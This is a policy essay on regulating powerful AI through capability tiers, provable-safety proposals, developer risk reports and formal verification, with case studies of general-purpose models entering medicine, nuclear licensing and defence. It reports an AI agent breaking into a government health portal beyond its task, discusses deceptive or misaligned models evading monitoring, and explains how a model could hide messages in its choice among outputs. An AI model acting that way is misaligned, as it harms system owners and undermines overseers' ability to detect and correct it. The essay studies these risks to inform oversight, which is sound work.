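Combining systems creates another gap. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, recommends building powerful tools from several AI components and ordinary programs, with people overseeing the whole. No component would come near human-level general AI. But if a company stopped supervising such a system, the whole might have all three properties even though each part had only one or two. A regulator who licensed the parts separately would miss this.

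### Other proposals for a capability threshold

Aguirre's tiers use the same triggers as the institute's but require less at RT3. The developer must present a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm and shows that the system meets requirements such as having a kill switch, but the case need not be a formal proof. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number.

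Aguirre would also change who pays for accidents. Developers of systems with all three properties would face *strict liability*, meaning they would owe compensation whether or not they were careless. They could avoid it by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that they used less than a tenth of the permitted computation. Courts could apply this rule before a new agency had written any technical standards. However, no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and he agrees that only regulation can deal with risks on that scale.

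Dalrymple and colleagues place the burden of proof on developers "above some risk or capability thresholds" but don't specify the thresholds. They come closest when they write that strong guarantees become increasingly critical from level 3 of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL-3) upwards, where they expect tests alone to be insufficient. ASL-3 begins where a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomy. A model could reach that point without human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, so their threshold is probably below RT3.

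Wasil and colleagues ask regulators to set a limit for each kind of risk and developers to show that they stay under it. Their illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for losing control of AI systems and one in 1,000 for an economic shock. They don't give a period, so a limit could apply to a year or to the whole life of a model. The first limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a one in 100,000 chance of losing control would mean 80,000 expected deaths if it killed all eight billion people.

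Developers could meet these limits with evidence from tests, from a model's internals or from the way they built it. One proposed check would require the developer to tell deceptive models from honest ones using only their internals, on questions that both answer identically. Wasil and colleagues also describe a *safe-by-design* option. If researchers found a way to build powerful AI with mathematical guarantees, governments might have to require it for every model above a certain capability. They expect such a method to cost more or take longer than deep learning, so companies would not adopt it on their own. This option is close to the division proposed for the strict tier, but the method it depends on does not exist yet.

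Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would require proofs of safety whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold. They argue that proof is the only way to control human-level general AI, because a sufficiently capable adversary will find any weakness that a proof does not rule out. As in Russell's well-founded AI, chips would not run programs that lack a proof of safety. Other devices would make their own checks. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, both the machine that makes the DNA and the drone meant to spread the virus would require a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful systems that people deploy to be mostly ordinary code, with neural networks helping to discover it.

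Even this proposal divides effort to some extent. The proofs would have to match the risk, and they would first cover nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, then AI chips and the factories that make them. The main doubt is whether anyone can write the specifications. Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can model enough of the physical world for such proofs, even though no AI can do what is provably impossible.

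### Developers' own capability tiers

The leading AI companies also sort their models by capability, but they respond to a dangerous model by adding protections around it. Anthropic's original levels run from ASL-1, for models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, to ASL-4 and above, for models at roughly human level or beyond. The company based them on the American government's biosafety levels. A laboratory handling a more dangerous virus adds airlocks and protective suits but doesn't redesign the virus. Similarly, a developer whose model reaches a higher level may guard the weights against theft, filter dangerous answers and monitor the model's behavior, but the model is still a large neural network that nobody can verify.

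Dalrymple and colleagues compare these levels with safety integrity levels (SILs). The resemblance is limited because each SIL has a maximum failure rate, while the ASL definitions do not include one. The developer can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons.

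The same document argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. It says that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had it. If those phrases mean 2 percent and 60 percent, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 0.02 × 0.4, or one in 125. Something else would have to reduce the risk 800-fold to reach the one in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest. The obvious candidate is that the model is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

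Outside reviewers reached much the same view. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

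The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, so they may have missed both reassuring and alarming evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, the assurance weakens as the model improves, just when a capability tier should require more assurance. Anthropic's wording has already shifted slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later Anthropic called the risk "low", though the two assessments may not use the same scale.

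It is also becoming harder to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data than the October review. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Measuring a model's intentions is harder still. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for doing so, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

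### Closed domains and open-ended systems

These weaknesses strengthen the case for a guarantee, but the systems that seem to need one most are also the hardest to guarantee. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who has worked on safety at Anthropic, made this complaint in a public exchange with Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors. He had attended the workshop where the group drafted its paper on guaranteed safe AI and was offered co-authorship. He wrote that advocates of the approach discuss closed, scientifically well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that they are important.

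The physics of a power grid is well known, and engineers can write down safe limits for voltage and frequency. They could plausibly prove that a controller stays within those limits. But people don't fear that a grid controller will deceive its developers or escape. A general-purpose agent might do both, and nobody can write down everything it could do or which of its effects would be harmful.

Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks guarantees suit domains where the science is solid and behaviour isn't chaotic, and she doesn't expect them to produce safe chatbots. As with the dose limiter, the proof would cover a network's outputs, not its weights, and the network would run in a secure environment.

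She responds to the objection that this approach is too narrow by saying that engineers could repeat the process in many places. Each guaranteed system would do one job, but together they could manage electricity grids, supply chains and parts of scientific research. Guarantees could also protect the targets of a hostile person or a rogue model. If engineers had verified the software that runs critical infrastructure, a capable attacker could do less damage, even if the attacker's own AI had no guarantee.

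Ammann applies the same idea to biology. Because nobody can predict exactly how a new virus would affect a patient, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling each one against each protein on the cell's surface. A machine that makes DNA could reject every sequence that failed this check. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require a perfect model of the body. She admits that the check is beyond current methods.

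Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that cautious models of this kind can be both sound and useful. The warehouse truck has this problem on a small scale, because a proof that allows for a wet floor makes it brake too early on dry days. Whether a cautious model leaves enough room to work depends on the domain, and he reasonably asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. His other objection, that runtime monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real, is weaker because a monitor can detect when one of the guarantee's assumptions has failed. For example, an insulin pump's monitor could detect glucose falling faster than the pump's world model allows.

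Ammann also addresses the worry that a very capable model might hide messages in its outputs. Suppose it plans a day's electricity supply and 1,024 plans are equally cheap and safe. It can pass on ten bits of information by choosing among them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. She would require a proof that the chosen plan is the only correct one. The model could then only give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where that requirement is too strict, engineers could limit the number of acceptable answers.

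This works for problems with a single provable answer, but few conversations are like that. Ammann had said that one reason advanced models may become unsafe to deal with directly is that they could exploit human psychology. Another researcher asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. He also asked, if the plan was to confine advanced models to tasks with formally checkable answers, what share of economically valuable work those tasks make up. Ammann says only that there are more suitable domains than one might think.

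Ammann's approach also relies on the secure environment while developers train and test the model, before any verified application exists. In the 2026 hacking tests, a configuration error gave models access to the internet. Her narrow applications would still leave a regulator to decide whether to permit those models with current safeguards or forbid them until someone finds a better design.

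## How general-purpose models enter restricted fields

The proposal's third premise is that rules and technical checks can keep trained models out of the strict tier, except where an assurable design contains them. Experience suggests that this is hard. General-purpose models have entered medicine, nuclear licensing, government computing and defence, sometimes because the people in charge wanted them there.

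The danger of using a general-purpose model in a restricted field depends on what the model does there. In leakage of *advice*, a person reads the model's output and decides what to do, so they may catch mistakes. In leakage of *control*, the output takes effect without anyone deciding or having a chance to catch mistakes, as when software opens a valve or sends commands to another computer.

### Doctors and patients who consult a chatbot

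Doctors can bring general-purpose models into hospitals on their phones. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians surveyed in the winter of 2023–24. Some described asking ChatGPT for second opinions, possible diagnoses and help with rare cases, mostly through personal accounts on their own devices. EU law requires software intended for diagnosis or treatment to pass a conformity assessment before clinical use, and ChatGPT had not passed one. The survey included only physicians who already used some form of AI, so it can't show how common the practice is.

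The publisher Wolters Kluwer surveyed 518 healthcare staff in December 2025. Of these, 17 percent said they had used an AI tool that their organisation had not authorised, and one in ten said they had used one for direct patient care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. These figures are rough. Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals and benefits if hospitals worry about unauthorised ones, but some staff probably did not admit to breaking the rules.

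Authorised use is much more common. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 percent of physicians said they used AI for at least one task in their practice. The most common task was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 percent. Seventeen percent used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024. The survey does not separate chatbots from specialised medical tools.

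The largest study concerns OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for answering clinical questions rather than a general-purpose chatbot. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that time, American clinicians sent it 270 million queries, 51.9 percent of which concerned clinical decisions. This growth shows how quickly doctors adopt a trained model they find useful, without waiting for a guarantee.

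In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether instructions could stop the language models GPT-4 and Llama-3, both now several generations old, from acting as medical devices. In the United States, some medical software counts as a device that needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's guidance exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided the clinician can understand the basis for its recommendations. The FDA assumes that clinicians can't adequately review such recommendations in a time-critical emergency.

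The researchers gave each model one or more examples of answers that would stay within the exemption. They then played a clinician who described a case, asked for advice, and asked again as the patient's condition changed. They ran every combination of inputs five times because language models can answer the same question differently each time.

Both models still gave advice that would make them medical devices, especially in emergencies, as Weissman explains in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. For a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which takes training. The cases were simulated, so the study didn't measure how often doctors follow the advice or what happens to patients. Newer models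 may also be better at following instructions to avoid such advice.

### General models inside specialised products

A hospital that bans chatbots may still buy a product with a general-purpose model inside. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, wrote that companies were already selling some health applications based on language models and would soon release others. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* gives the example of Nuance's DAX Copilot, which works inside Epic, a widely used electronic health record system, to record consultations and write the clinical notes. Applications like this can fall outside medical device rules if their makers did not design them for medical purposes or to replace clinical judgment.

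An AI tool that a hospital buys to write notes can later start to influence treatment. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes how a documentation tool might use the recorded consultation to suggest a set of orders, such as tests and drugs. The model behind the tool may belong to the same family as a consumer chatbot. If the supplier adds order suggestions in a routine update, the hospital may never have assessed the tool for that use.

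Suppliers who openly sell an adapted model as a medical device face another difficulty, which *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines under EU law. The manufacturer has to define, estimate and reduce the device's risks, then monitor those that remain. This is manageable for a program that only looks for fractures in X-rays. A general-purpose model with extra training on cardiology letters can still answer a question about insulin, and its manufacturer can't list everything else a user might ask.

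### Safety documents and code

A model can also affect a critical system without running inside it. Before a nuclear reactor can operate, engineers have to write thousands of pages of analysis to persuade a regulator that it is safe. The United States now allows at most 18 months to license a commercial reactor design. Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy is using its national laboratories to help meet the deadlines, and that the Oak Ridge and Idaho laboratories have made agreements with AI companies.

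In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, who both work on the safety of critical systems, object to using language models to draft nuclear licensing documents because the models often produce plausible errors. The institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wants the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. It argues in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* that even tiny errors can breach safety thresholds and lead to widespread exposure to radiation.

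Supporters answer that engineers remain responsible. Guerra and Khlaaf quote a description of the AI as working from past licensing data to produce drafts "ready for review and refinement". This defence is reasonable if reviewers check the underlying analysis rather than only proofread the text. If an application contains 5,000 technical statements, the model gets one in 200 wrong, and reviewers catch 95 percent of the errors, one or two errors would remain on average. Human authors also make mistakes, so the model is worse only if more errors survive review than before. But an engineer correcting a fluent draft may not think through how the reactor could fail, as they would have to when writing the safety analysis themselves.

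The defence also depends on keeping the human reviewers. In the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf says Energy Department slides show a more ambitious use of AI, including "the elimination of human intervention". If the department did this, the model's advice would become close to control, because its analysis would determine how the plant is built or run.

The same problem arises in software. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to write the insulin pump's dose limiter, and the code fails to allow for sensor error. At a reading of 180 with half a unit of insulin active, the limiter would permit 1.7 units instead of 1.3. If the patient's true glucose were 160, the insulin could lower it to 50, below the limit of 70. A verifier would reject this code whoever wrote it, so using a chatbot would do no harm. But if the chatbot had also drafted the world model and left out sensor error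 there too, the verifier would approve the faulty limiter.

### An agent in a government health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained both public and non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Nobody had asked the agent to attack a government health system or decided to use a general-purpose model in one.

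An OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal began on 18 June. OpenAI noticed it in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox. The agency responsible took another five days to notify Australia's cyber intelligence service. The agent had also reached three other government systems.

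The known harm was small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. The portal publishes statistics and does not treat patients or pay claims, so the agent did not control Australian health care. But it took unauthorised actions on a government computer, and for about two months neither OpenAI nor the government knew.

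A rule about who may use AI in health care would not have prevented this, because health research is an ordinary use and an agent with internet access can reach any weakly protected system online. OpenAI could have confined the agent better, and the government could have made the portal harder to break into. Securing the portal would be an example of Ammann's idea of verifying the software that an attacker might target.

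### When the authority invites the model in

Barriers work differently when the organisation responsible for a restricted field wants to use the model. Hospitals already use general-purpose models on a small scale. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in a hospital medicine division at the Mayo Clinic. Of the 20 clinicians who answered the first survey, 18 used the model. They first used it mainly for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks, and later more for documentation, summaries and research. The sample is tiny, but the pilot shows that general-purpose models can enter hospitals with managers' knowledge.

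Mistakes have more serious consequences in defence, where they can kill civilians. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate about dangerous AI had concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had neglected armed forces' existing and planned use of commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. They also warned that a commercial model gives an enemy new ways to attack the military systems connected to it. They concluded that military AI might need to be separated from commercial models altogether.

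The United States has moved in the other direction, which led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 26 February, Anthropic refused such a term. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

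Anthropic challenged this in two courts. By late August, district judge Rita Lin had ruled in its favour and called the Pentagon's conduct retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. But on 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

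The appeal concerns the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier and will not settle whether a language model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. "Any lawful use" still leaves some limits, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and military competition gives it a reason to do so. The dispute counts against the third premise, because the limit Anthropic tried to keep was a private version of the strict tier, and the Pentagon responded by removing Anthropic as a supplier.

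### Rules about intended purpose

Most product rules apply based on what a manufacturer says its product is for. This works well for a scalpel or a heart monitor. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer can avoid medical device rules by not advertising it for medicine, even if millions of people ask it medical questions.

A developer that sells a medical version of a general-purpose model may give up the defence that the model is not intended for medical use. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Health, because its intended use includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms. They want the FDA to treat it as a medical device. Their argument would not cover ordinary ChatGPT, even when someone types the same symptoms into it.

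Article 25 of the EU's AI Act is meant to close this gap. If a company changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk, the company legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. For example, a firm that turned a chatbot into a tool for deciding which emergency patients a hospital should see first would have to meet those duties.

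The original developer must normally help the new provider with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a developer when someone misuses its product, but it also lets a developer sell to everyone and leave the difficult work to its customers by adding a sentence to its terms. Separate rules require most developers of general-purpose models to give basic documentation to companies that build on them.

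Article 25 restrains suppliers fairly well, because they are identifiable companies with products that an inspector can examine. It does much less to restrain a doctor who consults a chatbot on a phone, because it isn't clear that asking one question changes the chatbot's intended purpose, and the authorities would rarely find out. It does not help with the Medicare breach, in which nobody repurposed anything, or with armed forces, which the Act excludes. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules also postpones the duties that Article 25 passes on.

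American rules are still being developed. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's proposal to judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. This approach is close to the distinction between advice and control, and it would cover a note-taking tool that began to issue orders. The Chamber, which represents businesses, also insists that the rules should not cover software outside the legal definition of a device, so an ordinary chatbot could remain exempt.

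### Terms of use and refusals

Developers can forbid dangerous uses in their terms. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose language models carry warnings against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly does so. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, put the misuse of chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. The ranking reflects expert opinion, not a count of injuries, but it suggests that specialists don't expect the terms to change behaviour much.

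A developer can also train the model to refuse requests in restricted fields. This is stronger than a ban in the terms of service because it takes effect when someone uses the model. Companies have used similar methods, with some success, to stop models from giving out dangerous information. Weissman suggests using them to keep an authorised medical model from answering questions outside its approved use. But in his own tests, GPT-4 and Llama-3 kept giving device-like advice even when given examples of how to avoid it.

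Companies have a commercial reason to let chatbots answer medical questions, because the answers are popular and a chatbot that refuses to discuss a rash will lose users to one that doesn't. EMARKETER describes a study in which 26 percent of AI answers to medical questions carried a warning in 2022 and 1 percent did in 2025. The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a warning, so these figures overstate how unguarded the answers have become. But every model in the study gave fewer warnings over time.

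Weissman also considers authorising models for "generalized" decision support, which he thinks would probably be easier than holding a model to one use. That would reduce leakage because the authorisation would cover what people already do with the models. However, he doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across so many uses, so the authorisation could not rest on a guarantee of safety.

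### Separate networks, purchasing and liability

The most dependable technical way to keep a model from controlling equipment is to put the equipment on a network with no outside connection. CISA's advice to limit AI systems' access to plant networks is a step in that direction. Properly configured separation would stop a stray agent from reaching a pump, but the Stuxnet worm reached an isolated Iranian nuclear site, probably on a USB stick. Separation also doesn't stop people from acting on a model's bad advice, and the network's owner can install a model inside it. The Pentagon had integrated Claude into its own information systems before ordering its removal.

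That order shows that a purchasing decision can remove a model from an organisation as large as the Pentagon within 180 days, which few other barriers can do. A hospital group could use the same power for safety by refusing any product whose supplier won't disclose which model it contains and when that model changes. But purchasing rules serve the buyer's aims, and the Pentagon used its rules against the supplier that wanted limits. A rule that binds the buyer has to come from someone else, such as a legislature.

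Liability gives people a financial reason to respect the boundary. In the American Medical Association's survey, 31 percent of physicians chose clear liability rules as the regulatory action that would most increase their trust in AI, the largest share for any action. Doctors fear being blamed for a machine's mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible. They argue the companies are best able to evaluate their own products.

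This is sensible for products embedded in hospital systems, because the developer can test the model far more thoroughly than a clinic can. Relieving doctors of all responsibility would be unwise, since they would then have less reason to check the output. Liability is weakest where use is secret, because a patient who receives bad advice can't sue over a chatbot consultation that nobody recorded, and a doctor who fears blame may be more careful to hide the use. Liability also has little effect in defence, where American law bars negligence claims over combat in wartime.

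### How well people filter advice

If the barriers can't keep advice out, the person who reads it becomes the main safeguard. The calculation is the same as for a runtime monitor. If one answer in 50 is dangerous and doctors catch nine in ten of those, one in 500 of all answers is dangerous and goes uncaught. If they catch only half, the rate is one in 100.

In Harvard Medical School's study, clinicians often used OpenEvidence for questions outside their own specialty, where they most need help and are least able to recognise a wrong answer. This is a reason to doubt the higher catch rate. Doctors may also get worse at checking as they depend more on the tools. In the American Medical Association's survey, 28 percent were clearly concerned about losing their own skills, and 70 percent were concerned about students and residents. The survey measured opinions rather than skill, but students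 and residents will do much of the checking in future.

Even if clinicians catch nearly all of a model's dangerous answers, many can get through when the model is heavily used. OpenEvidence received about 140 million queries about clinical decisions in two and a half years. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous and clinicians caught 99 percent of those, they would still miss 1,400. Some of the patients affected might have fared worse without the tool, because tired doctors working from memory also make mistakes. The errors would be a serious medical problem but not a single catastrophe, because they would be spread over many patients and years.

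A human reviewer can approve a system's output without checking it properly. If a clinician approves a suggested set of orders every few seconds, or an officer has to confirm hundreds of targets in a day, the system is officially only advisory, but its output effectively determines the decision. A regulator should therefore ask whether the reviewer has the time, knowledge and information to disagree, and how often the reviewer does.

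### The comparison with off-label prescribing

Drugs are also often used outside the limits regulators set, yet few people conclude that drug approval is pointless. Regulators approve a drug for stated conditions, but American doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called *off-label* prescribing. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21 percent of prescriptions for 160 common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

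A study of more than 46,000 patients in Quebec by Tewodros Eguale and colleagues (2016) suggests that the boundary between approved and off-label drug uses still matters. Approved uses led to 12.5 harmful reactions per 10,000 person-months, compared with 21.7 for off-label uses without strong evidence. Off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones. So the added harm came from prescribing without strong evidence rather than from off-label use itself.

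The comparison with off-label drugs understates the risks of chatbots in some ways. An off-label drug has passed safety tests for another condition, a pharmacist sees the prescription, and the patient's record shows what the doctor prescribed. A doctor who consults a chatbot on a private phone leaves no such record, and nobody has approved the chatbot for any medical use. But a doctor can ignore a chatbot's answer, while a drug acts directly on the body.

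Simple arithmetic shows how much protection survives. Suppose an assurable design fails once in a million uses and a trained model once in 1,000. If trained models do 21 percent of the strict tier's work, the average failure rate is

0.21 × 1/1,000 + 0.79 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 4,700.

This average failure rate is nearly five times lower than if trained models were used for everything, but about 200 times higher than with the assurable design alone. Improving the assurable design further would hardly change the average, whereas reducing leakage to 1 percent would lower it to about one in 91,000. Where failures are frequent and each has limited effects, as in prescribing, leakage reduces the proposal's benefit but doesn't eliminate it.

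Widespread compliance offers less protection where a single failure could be a catastrophe. If 100 controllers could each black out an entire country, and each uses an assurable design with a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, the chance of a national blackout that year is about one in 10,000. If one operator instead installs a trained model that fails once in 1,000 years on average, the chance rises to about one in 910, even though the other 99 operators obeyed the rule.

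Leakage of control is easier to prevent than leakage of advice because someone has to connect a model to a controller, and an inspector can look for the connection. A verified limiter like the insulin pump's would also keep working even if the operator had broken the rules about which model may send commands. The division by component is therefore more resistant to leakage than a list of restricted fields. But a limiter doesn't help if an authority decides to remove it, and for many military decisions nobody has been able to specify one.

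## Letting trained models build the assured systems

People bring general-purpose models into restricted fields because the models are useful, but much of that usefulness is available without running a model in the strict tier. A trained model can write a program for the strict tier, along with a proof that the program meets its safety specification, and a small piece of trusted software can check the proof. The program goes into service, without the model, only once the proof passes. If the proof fails, the model can try again.

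Nobody has to trust the model, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In Sha's sorting example, a quick check similarly made it safe to use a fast program that nobody could verify. But Sha's check has to run for every list, while a proof covers every input before the program first runs.

### From a specification to an accepted proof

The insulin pump's dose limiter is a small example. Engineers first write the specification in a form that the checker can process. As before, *g* is the glucose reading and *a* the units still active. Write *p* for the proposed dose and *d* for the dose the limiter allows. The true glucose level, *t*, is at least *g* − 20, because the sensor is off by at most 20. For every combination of these values, the limiter must ensure that

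- *d* ≥ 0, and
- if *d* > 0, then *t* − 50(*a* + *d*) ≥ 70.

Suppose a trained model proposes a program that works out a ceiling, *c* = (*g* − 90)/50 − *a*. The program delivers nothing if *c* is negative, and otherwise delivers the smaller of *p* and *c*. The checker rejects the model's proof, because *d* ≥ 0 does not follow from this code. A faulty proposal of −1 would produce a dose of −1, which some pump software might misread as a huge positive number. The model adds a line that turns negative proposals into zero, and submits a new proof:

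1. The program delivers either nothing or the smaller of two numbers that are not negative, so *d* ≥ 0.
2. If *d* > 0, the program delivered no more than the ceiling, so *d* ≤ (*g* − 90)/50 − *a*.
3. Multiplying by 50 and rearranging gives 50(*a* + *d*) ≤ *g* − 90.
4. Since *t* ≥ *g* − 20, it follows that *t* − 50(*a* + *d*) ≥ (*g* − 20) − (*g* − 90) = 70.

The checker confirms that each line follows from the code, the assumptions or the lines before it, then accepts the proof. These four lines cover every reading and every proposal, including ones that no tester would think to try. A proof for a real pump would be longer, partly because it would have to allow for the way computers round numbers.

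### What people still have to trust

Even with an accepted proof, people have to trust several other things:

- the specification, since the checker can't tell whether 70 is the right limit
- the world model, including the assumption that one unit lowers glucose by at most 50
- the checker, and any axioms, which are statements that the proof takes for granted
- the compiler and other software needed to run the program, unless the proof covers them too
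- the hardware

Some of these have already failed in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text should have returned an empty text according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both versions could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was not in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The proof depended on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, which users can see by having Lean list the proof's axioms. The developers fixed the bug within five days.

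Another failure involved lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes removing the proofs and having a Claude agent attack the code. More than 105 million trial runs produced no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed one in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program needs to run. They also showed that a 156-byte file could crash the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, but an attacker would target the parts they didn't cover.

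A flaw in the checker matters more when an AI writes the proofs. A mathematician's mistakes are unlikely to trigger an obscure bug, but a model that keeps submitting proofs until one passes may find the bug by accident. Checking each proof with several independent programs reduces this risk. The Lean project's slides (Lean, 2026) list a reference kernel written in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself.

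### Verified software before AI

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, a *microkernel*, the core part of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each may access. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and about 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and improving the proof tools took nine more, which works out to about 450 lines of finished code per person-year. It is almost as fast as a similar unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206. According to Heiser (2026), seL4 now runs in security- and safety-critical systems.

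DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether such software could withstand attack. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, hired a *red team* of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with several vehicles and their documentation and source code. The red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it ignores any message without valid credentials. Sixteen months into the programme, the red team tried for another six weeks and couldn't break in.

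In a harder test, the researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. They confined an unverified camera application to its own compartment and gave the red team full control of that compartment. After six weeks, the red team had not escaped it or disrupted the vehicles' operation. One attack destroyed the quadcopter's camera application in mid-air, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. This result supports the division by component, because a small verified kernel contained unverified software.

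Failing to break in for six weeks does not prove that nobody can. The programme also excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. Its proofs were mainly about resisting intruders, so they would not have shown that a pilot's route was safe.

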